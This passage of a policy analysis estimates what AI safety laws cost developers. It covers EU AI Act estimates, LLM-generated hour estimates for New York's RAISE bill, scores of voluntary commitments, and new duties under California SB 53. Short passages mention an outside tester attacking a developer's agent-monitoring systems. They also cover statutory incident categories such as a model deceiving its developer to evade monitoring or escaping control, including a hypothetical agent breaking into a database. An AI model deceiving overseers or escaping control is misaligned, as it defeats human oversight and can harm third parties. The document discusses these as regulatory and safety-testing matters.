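The coverage error multiplied the estimated cost by 10, and the baseline error multiplied it by about 1.3. The size of each error in euros depends on which is corrected first. Correcting coverage first removes €28.2 billion, and correcting the baseline then removes another €0.7 billion. In the reverse order, the baseline correction removes €7.1 billion and the coverage correction €21.8 billion. Either way, coverage accounts for at least three quarters of the exaggeration. Without the questionable catch-up, the baseline error would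 fall to around €3 billion before any correction for coverage.

Mueller had good reason to use the higher market forecast, since Renda and colleagues considered it the more likely of the two. Under the lower forecast, the same four sums run from €13.6 billion down to €1.0 billion.

Mueller responded to the Commission's objections in Tech Monitor. He called the 10 percent assumption arbitrary and argued that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. The Commission answered that the law would not treat every AI application in those sectors as high-risk. CEPS points out that in education, the high-risk category covered only systems that assess students or determine who gets access. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent of all AI systems to be high-risk.

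Mueller reasonably argued that nobody knew what share of AI spending the law would cover and that regulators could extend the list, but this does not justify his figure. If the share had been 35 percent, the five-year cost would have been about €11 billion with no allowance for existing practice, and about €8.5 billion with the study's allowance.

On the baseline, the Commission argued that companies have to make their products robust and accurate anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that if that were true, there would be less need for the law.

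They also disagreed about the cost to small companies. Mueller warned that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, mostly for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking its own work. Renda and colleagues had estimated that setting one up would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. CEPS thinks Mueller added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together. Only a company without any such system would pay the full amount. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their own impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system.

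In effect, Mueller set b at 0 for this duty and the Commission set it at 1, but neither value fits every company. Experts told Renda and colleagues that most established medical device makers already had such systems, while many software-only companies were facing the cost of certifying theirs for the first time.

The documents caused some of the confusion. Haataja and Bryson explain in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's impact assessment uses the study as its main source but leaves out some cost categories. They consider it critical to treat the two as separate sources, which the Center for Data Innovation did not do. The €31 billion figure has persisted anyway, appearing in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites sources from 2025.

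A coverage error this large is unlikely with the American frontier laws, because they apply to a handful of identifiable companies. The baseline matters more for these laws, because those companies include the ones most likely to be doing the work already.

### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers models much closer to those in the frontier laws. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, wanted stricter rules for these models than EU negotiators were then discussing. It estimated the cost of the duties in Article 28b, which the European Parliament had proposed that June, because the nonprofit considered this the most demanding text under negotiation.

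The paper aimed to count only incremental costs. It excluded work developers were already doing, such as training models to filter harmful speech, and counted three kinds of new work. The table shows the smallest and largest models it considered, measured by the number of computing operations used to train them. The larger model is at the threshold in the state laws.

| | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
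|---|---|---|
| Extra internal testing | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside testing | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society believed that all the affected companies already had red-teaming staff. It assumed that for internal testing, a developer would need to add five people to that staff for three months per model, or longer for larger models, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to about €425,000 a year. For outside testing, it assumed that each expert would charge $3,000 a day, and that nine out of ten of the largest models would fail the first evaluation and need a second.

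Most of these assumptions raise the estimated cost, but the baseline lowers it. The Future Society learned about existing practice from public documents, such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, and from interviews with experts at leading companies and testing organizations. Its baseline therefore describes practice at leading companies. A developer without a red team would have to build one first, and the estimate includes no figure for that. It also omits cybersecurity, although Article 28b required an appropriate level of it.

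The percentages also depend on how one counts the investment. The Future Society included the full price of the training chips in each model's investment. For GPT-4, that meant about 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, plus the networking hardware. Compliance for GPT-4 would cost about €1 million, or 0.22 percent of the €457 million investment. If the developer used the same hardware to train four models and divided the price among them, the share would be about 0.7 percent.

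Even so, the choice of baseline probably doesn't change the conclusion that the cost is small next to the investment. If a developer with no safety program had to spend another €10 million per model (an invented figure) to catch up with the leaders, the total cost for the largest model would still be only about 0.6 percent of the investment. The 17 percent in the Commission's study is much higher mainly because the product it describes costs €170,000, so a few weeks of staff time make up a large part of the price.

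### Rinehart's estimate for the New York bill

In a June 2025 article, Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated the cost of the RAISE bill. He used several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. He described the first-year work as roughly a full-time job for one person.

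Rinehart (2025) had tried the method three months earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, on two California privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers. He prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours compliance would take. Their estimates were mostly higher than the official ones, which he concluded might be too optimistic. He also called all the numbers "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a gut check.

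Rinehart does not mention in either article asking the models to leave out work that the company would do anyway. This may explain part of the difference from the official estimates. For the privacy rule on automated decisions, the economists who advised California wrote that they based their hours on their understanding of the "regulatory delta", meaning what the new rule added to existing requirements. They estimated 240 to 360 hours, while Claude and Grok gave 450 to 730. A model that counts everything a company must do will give a higher number than an economist who counts only what is new, even if both are right about how long each task takes.

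One of the outputs for the New York bill appears to be public. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* is written as a compliance officer's assessment for a frontier company and does not include the prompt. It estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 for later years, totals that closely match the top of Rinehart's ranges. It breaks the first year down as follows.

| Task | First-year hours |
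|---|---|
| Writing safety and security protocols | 400–600 |
| Legal and compliance work, including contract review | 400–500 |
| Arranging third-party audits | 300–400 |
| Keeping records | 200–300 |
| Whistleblower protection | 200–250 |
| Publishing protocols and sending them to the state | 150–200 |
| Extra steps before training, if applicable | 150–200 |
| Incident reporting | 100–150 |
| Sum of the rows | 1,900–2,600 |

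The items add up to 200 hours less than the total given in the output. For later years, they add up to between 800 and 1,115 hours, which is 400 to 500 hours less than the stated total. The output also gives maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, while Rinehart's article describes fines of 5 to 15 percent of computing costs, so the two may refer to different versions of the bill.

The estimate of 400 to 600 hours to write a protocol makes no deduction for existing practice. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks well before June 2025, and the other Seoul signatories had promised to publish their own. A company with a framework would need less time, although it would still need some to compare its text with the statute.

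### The estimate with existing practice included

Rinehart did not convert his hour estimates for the New York bill into dollars. The next table converts them at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in one of the California assessments he examined, and applies three values of b to his whole first-year range. The last column compares the cost with the current act's $500 million revenue threshold.

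| Business-as-usual share (b) | Added hours | Added cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070–2,810 | $108,000–$283,000 | 0.022–0.057% |
| 0.5 | 535–1,405 | $54,000–$141,000 | 0.011–0.028% |
| 0.9 | 107–281 | $11,000–$28,000 | 0.002–0.006% |

Existing practice makes a difference of at most about $254,000 here, which is very little for a company of this size. Even at a deliberately high wage of $1,000 an hour, the 2,810 hours would cost $2.8 million, or 0.56 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The share would be lower for every company above it.

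But 0.9 is probably too high a value to apply to all the hours. Applying it only to writing the protocols, and treating everything else as new, lowers the itemized total from 1,900–2,600 hours to 1,540–2,060, or by about a fifth. The bill would create much of the remaining work, such as sending documents to a state agency, posting the notices it prescribes and checking contracts for terms it forbids. Supporters of the bill were right that leading developers already had safety protocols, but accounting for those protocols removes only a small part of this estimate.

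New York has since rewritten the bill and removed the audit requirement. Without the 300 to 400 hours for audits, the range above falls to 1,240–1,660 hours, or about $125,000 to $167,000. This is only a rough guide to the cost of the current act because other requirements changed too.

### Official figures and actual spending

The closest thing to an official estimate of what frontier developers would pay comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden's executive order on AI. The rule would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected between zero and 15 respondents and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

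Rinehart divided the 5,000 hours by 15 to get 333 hours per company, and pointed out that Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours was more than three times as high. But if the rule had applied to only five companies, the bureau's total would have come to 1,000 hours each. Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. The bureau's estimate covers a survey that companies would not have filled in without the rule, so b is close to 0 for the reporting itself, whatever testing a company already does.

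California's official figures concern the state's own budget. In an analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature described the cost to the state's Department of Justice as "likely in the low millions of dollars annually." That is comparable to Rinehart's highest first-year figure for eight companies combined, about $2.3 million at the lawyers' wage. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), published in January, covers a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It estimates that the measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties that companies would pay. The report calls it "uncertain" whether the measure would change companies' profits or employment in California enough to affect tax revenue.

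None of the estimates in this section uses a developer's record of what it spent to comply with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A few companies now have such records. Even one company's accounts, if they separated the work the law added from work the company already did, would be better evidence than a language model's guess at the hours required.

### What hours of paperwork leave out

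The itemized output for the New York bill includes time to write a testing procedure and record the results, but not to run the tests. For audits, it includes the developer's time but not the auditor's fee. It has no item for protecting model weights. Testing and security are probably among the most expensive safety practices on the list, and leading developers already do a good deal of both. Adding them would sharply raise the gross cost and make the value of b matter much more than it does in the table above.

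The estimates also leave out the cost of delay. Suppose a hypothetical developer has $500 million in annual revenue, or about $9.6 million a week, and a new model would raise that by 10 percent. A one-week delay required by law would lose the company about $1 million in sales, more than three times the highest paperwork cost in the table, though some of those sales might only come later. The delay is an added cost only if the company would have released the model sooner without the law. In Bores's example of competitors cutting their testing time, a law that prevented the cuts could delay each model by months, and hardly any of that delay would show up as hours of compliance work.

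ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists effects that Mueller left out of his cost estimate because he could not quantify them, such as investors avoiding European start-ups and founders moving to countries with fewer rules. Those effects seem less likely under the state laws, which exempt small companies from most duties and apply to developers that do business in the state, wherever they are based.

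## How fully do developers keep their voluntary commitments?

The cost estimates so far rest mostly on guesses about what AI companies already do. Some practices have better evidence, because several groups have read the companies' policies and model reports and scored them. An analyst can't use these scores directly as b, the business-as-usual share in the formula for added cost, but they show which practices are common and which companies have the most left to do.

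### Scores on the White House commitments

The most detailed scoring covers the commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In a study published in 2025, researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The three indicators for protecting model weights, for example, were whether the company had described its cybersecurity practices for the weights, ran a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. Companies earned points only where the public could check the evidence. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model as of December 31, 2024.

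Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments. For example, the commitments don't specify what a company must do to "protect children." Where the wording was vague, the team gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard.

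The average score was 53 percent and the median 50 percent. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The next table separates the published scores of these six companies from those of the other ten.

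| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of audio and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Helping with large social problems | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
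| Protecting model weights | 23% | 44% | 10% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 74% | 41% |

The figure for watermarking is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models, including Anthropic, automatically got full marks. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls from 53 to 47 percent.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average, which the researchers give as 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company. In their table, the researchers credit it with all three indicators, but in the text they say that no company met all three and 11 met none. Palantir is not a frontier developer, so the discrepancy does not affect the six Forum members' scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google met one, and Meta met none. Meta was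 publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect.

Red-teaming was also much less common than the companies' promises would suggest. The researchers found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies (the six Forum members and Nvidia) and of red-teaming by outsiders at eight, not including Amazon and Microsoft. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitment, which include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself. Amazon, for example, described several rounds of red-teaming, but the researchers found no sign that it had tested for self-copying or for what a model can do with outside tools.

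OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies that shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. By 2026, according to CSIS, five developers had such agreements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the 2024 scores for this practice are now too low.

Companies did better on public reporting. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. But only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Despite its top score, OpenAI got no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses, both standard parts of a system card.

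### Why a score is not a business-as-usual share

Because only public evidence counted, a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it got the same zero as one that did nothing. The researchers acknowledge that full disclosure could weaken security, but point out that at least one company met every indicator, so some disclosure must be possible. The true value of b for weight security is probably higher than 0.44 for the six Forum members, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

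This matters less where a law requires publication. A company that has tested a model but not published the results still has to write them up, check them for trade secrets and release them. The testing is already part of its baseline, so an analyst should give testing and publishing separate values of b.

Other features of the method make the scores too high. A company could earn a point by describing a practice, and the researchers had no way to check whether staff followed it. They did reject some claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that they covered its AI systems, and received no credit either.

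The indicators also count equally, however much each costs to meet. Google met 23 of the 30 and Anthropic met 24, so their scores are only three percentage points apart. Suppose that protecting model weights made up half the cost of keeping all the commitments (an invented share) and that the other 27 indicators split the rest equally. Google met one of the three weight indicators and 22 of the others, which gives it a cost-weighted b of about 0.57. Anthropic met two weight indicators and also 22 of the others, which gives it about 0.74, so one indicator now separates the companies by 17 points. Google got no credit for cybersecurity practices for its weights or for a program to detect insider threats. If Google has one of these but hasn't published the evidence, the gap disappears, and if it has both, its score is higher than Anthropic's.

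One advantage of the scoring's date is that California passed its law nine months later, so that law cannot have caused much of the practice scored. Some of that practice may still have been a response to the EU AI Act, which was already in force, or to laws that companies expected.

### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

One of the Seoul promises, that each company would publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easy to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the 16 original signatories that month and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

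More companies published frameworks later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are harder to classify. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarized its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

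Sixty percent of the signatories have kept the promise, at least on paper. The share is higher among companies covered by the American laws, because every company Brookings named as probably covered by California's law has published a framework, as have Amazon and xAI.

The contents vary. METR looked for nine common elements in the 12 frameworks, including the following.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
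|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Stated times for testing, such as before release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

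METR counted what companies wrote, so the 11 frameworks that include weight security are evidence only of promises. Eight of those 11 companies had also signed the White House commitments, and three of the eight (Cohere, Meta and Nvidia) had shown no public evidence of protecting weights a year earlier. These three may have improved their security since then, had protections they didn't disclose, or promised something they had yet to do.

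A framework can also include an element in wording too weak to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and marked frameworks down for phrases like "may consider." Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

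A company with a score of 18 percent could follow every word of its framework and still do little of what a nuclear plant does, so these low scores don't mean that companies break their promises. They do suggest that many promises are too loose for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could at least have checked from the inside.

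At least one promise was clear enough to check. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber abilities, and that xAI removed them from the final version in August. An analyst who assumed xAI followed its written policy would have overstated its existing safety practices.

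Some of these grades are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, the newest being 3.4. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their own organization, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

### Grades from July 2026

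The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American school scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

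Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. The three companies with an F were xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

The overall grade is a poor guide to how much developers still have to do to comply with the state laws, because two of its six areas, current harms and existential safety, cover a good deal that those laws do not. Risk assessment and information sharing are closer to the legal duties. In risk assessment, Future of Life Institute reviewers gave the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a C+ each, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. In information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D.

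The reviewers' advice to each company is more useful for estimating costs than the grades, because each gap they found would mean new work if a law required the company to close it. They praised OpenAI's outside testing but told it to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, staff use a model widely. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They considered Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable on paper, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. At xAI they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

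The index has weaknesses. Unlike the White House scores, its scores cannot be recomputed from the evidence, because the reviewers each decided how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One of the seven reviewers also leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The index describes practice in mid-2026 well, but its date also makes it unsuitable as a baseline for California's law. The law had been in force for five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the institute's reviewers noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

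*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers narrower evidence, scoring developers on how openly they describe their models and how they build them. The average score was 40 out of 100, and Meta scored 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The average was 58 a year earlier, but Wan and colleagues changed the indicators in between, which may explain part of the fall. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize transparency, since the industry has no common incentive to disclose.

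### The spread between developers

The next table shows the four comparisons for the seven largest American developers they cover. Each column has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | METR: elements in framework, December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues: framework score, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute: grade average, July 2026 |
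|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 9 of 9 | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 9 of 9 | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 9 of 9 | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 9 of 9 | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 9 of 9 | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 8 of 9 | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 6 of 9 | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, and xAI is last in every column that includes it. The order in the middle is less certain. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments, while the Future of Life Institute put Meta well below because its reviewers also considered conduct and research. The companies barely differ in METR's column. If an analyst measured existing practice by whether a framework contains the usual headings, b would be close to 1 for almost every company.

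The White House scores omit xAI, which has the most left to do, because it never signed those commitments. Yet CSIS concluded that xAI and OpenAI were the only two developers clearly above California's computing threshold. If that is right, the law covers one company near the top of the table and one at the bottom. The 53 percent average, which is for 16 companies, including several that don't train frontier models, would then have little bearing on either.

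Even a correct average of b can hide how the added cost is split between developers, and it can give the wrong total. Suppose two developers each face gross costs of $10 million under a law, and b is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The average b of 0.5 gives the right total for added cost, $10 million before any cost of legal force, but the first developer pays $1 million of it and the second pays $9 million. If the gross costs also differ, the total is wrong too. With gross costs of $15 million for the first developer and $5 million for the second, the average still gives $10 million, but the true total is $6 million, or $14 million if the two amounts are reversed.

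Legislators may have intended the law to impose costs on developers that lagged behind. Those costs still count, and an estimate based only on the leading developers' practices omits them.

### Evidence from outside testers

Finding out whether a company's safeguards work requires testing them as well as reading its documents. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses internally to monitor its AI agents and keep them secure, and discovered several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by reading the company's policies. Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and letting an outsider attack its systems is good practice. Companies that don't allow such tests may have more vulnerabilities. The added cost of a law depends largely on what a company would do next without one. If Anthropic would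 repair the vulnerabilities anyway, the repairs belong in its baseline.

The evidence is firmer that some companies regularly let outsiders test their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations done in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. For these two companies, a legal duty to allow some outside testing would add little cost at first. METR also evaluated models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen), but it did so without their involvement, since anyone can download those models. These tests are therefore not evidence that either company voluntarily works with outside testers.

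METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Such a review is closer to an audit than model testing is, because the reviewer checks the company's reasoning as well as the model. But it is much narrower than a yearly check on whether a company follows its whole framework, and Anthropic could stop inviting reviewers at any time.

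### Which practices have good evidence behind them

The last table sorts the main practices by how strong the public evidence is that the seven American developers above follow them. "Widely done" means there is evidence that at least six do. "Done by some" means there is evidence for fewer, or that only a few follow the practice regularly. "Promised but unverified" covers practices that companies have committed to in writing but that outsiders have mostly been unable to check. Unless a row gives another source, the company counts come from the White House scores for the end of 2024, which do not cover xAI.

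| Practice | Strength of evidence | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Widely done | All seven have one, according to METR |
| Reporting what a new model can do | Widely done | All six scored companies |
| Internal red-teaming | Widely done | All six scored companies, though only two covered every promised risk |
| Publishing safety evaluations | Done by some | Five of six; xAI released Grok 4 without a model card |
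| Red-teaming by outsiders | Done by some | Four of six; METR has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023 |
| Giving the government access for testing | Done by some | Two of six at the end of 2024; five developers had agreements by 2026, according to CSIS |
| Outside review of a company's risk reports | Done by some | METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's in 2026 |
| Protecting model weights | Promised but unverified | In all seven frameworks, but no scored frontier developer had public evidence for all three indicators |
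| Halting development if safeguards fall short | Promised but unverified | In five of the seven frameworks in December 2025; four companies have since weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Internal checks on whether staff follow the framework | Promised but unverified | All seven frameworks mention oversight, but Stelling and colleagues found little detail on internal audits |
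| Protecting whistleblowers | Promised but unverified | Meta has a reasonable written policy, which the Future of Life Institute reviewers found it had undermined |

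## What do the California and New York laws add to earlier practice?

Most leading developers already published a safety framework and a report on each new model before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law made both compulsory and added duties to the state and employees that few companies, if any, had taken on voluntarily. New York's amended RAISE Act has most of the same requirements. It also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, requires large developers to register, and creates an office to supervise them.

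The table compares each duty with what leading developers did before September 2025. "Already common" means most of them did the same thing. "New in form" means they did the underlying work, but without the deadline or document the law requires. "New" means there is little or no public evidence that they did it.

| Duty | California, since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 | Compared with earlier practice |
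|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Same | Already common |
| Review of the framework | Yearly, with published reasons for material changes | Same | New in form |
| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Already common |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | New |
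| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | New |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and an anonymous channel | None | New |
| Ban on false statements about risk | Yes | Same | New in form |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | New |

The California column follows the text of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York column follows a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

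### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer in California must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions the developer takes, its use of outside testers, and its security for unreleased model weights. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

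The seven largest American developers had all published frameworks by December 2025, although xAI finished its final version only that August. Mistral and Inflection still had none, but neither CSIS nor Brookings names them among the companies the law probably covers. The topic with the least precedent is internal use, meaning what a company's own staff and systems do with a model, often before its release. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still telling OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier.

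The yearly review should add little cost for leading developers, since Anthropic has revised its framework far more often than once a year. The new requirement is that a developer must publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days of making it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with seven basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement, so a company that already publishes thorough system cards may only have to check them against the list.

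Some companies had gaps in their voluntary practices. Under SB 53, a release like xAI's launch of Grok 4 without a model card could violate two duties, because xAI's own framework had promised one of the missing disclosures. In the White House scores, Microsoft got no credit for publishing safety evaluations, and OpenAI got none for describing its flagship model's suitable uses. OpenAI could fix that omission by adding a paragraph.

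### Reports to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The closest precedent is the federal government's testing agreements with five developers, and CSIS's list of them does not include Meta or Amazon. None of these agreements involved regular reports to a state, so the duty is new for all seven companies. It probably adds little cost, though, because the expensive part is the assessment, and a developer that rarely makes one has little to summarize.

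Incident reports are also new. The companies that signed the White House commitments had promised to share information about risks with governments, but they had no fixed deadline. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

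Four events count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

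These definitions leave out some serious events. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody was hurt. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's database, the incident would usually count only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the last item describes.

Developers should therefore need to file few reports, and most of the cost lies in being ready to file one. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up systems that detect such incidents and procedures for distinguishing them from ordinary technical bugs. Developers have to maintain these even in years without an incident. Both states can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which would avoid some duplication, although New York would still require a copy.

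### Employees and public statements

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported violations of the law, so that protection is part of the baseline. SB 53 adds protection for employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The added protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger would have to rely on the older law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

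A large developer must also let these employees report concerns anonymously. It must update the employee each month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Little public evidence exists about the reporting channels companies had before the law. A company that already had a good channel would mainly need to add the monthly updates and the quarterly reports.

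The last duty in SB 53 is to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A truthful company already complies, but its lawyers will probably want to read system cards and blog posts more carefully before publication, and that extra review is part of the cost of making the practice law.

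### A law without a minimum standard

As enacted, SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own approach and then follow that description. It doesn't specify how many tests a developer must run, how well it must protect its weights, or how much risk is too much. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, likewise said that the July 2025 draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

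Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests on each new model, at a hypothetical $100,000 each. If it describes 20 tests in its framework, SB 53 adds nothing to its testing costs. If it promises 30, it must either spend another $1 million per model or revise the framework to promise 20 and publish its reasons. Revising is much cheaper, so the law gives companies some incentive to promise only what they already do. A competitor that runs and describes only five tests would not have to run more.

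This keeps the added cost low for lagging developers as well as leaders. The gap between xAI's and Anthropic's published scores therefore exaggerates the difference in what SB 53 costs them. xAI may have to write more documents and set up more procedures, but the law does not oblige it to match Anthropic's testing or security, and if its current practice is weak, an accurate framework would describe that weak practice.

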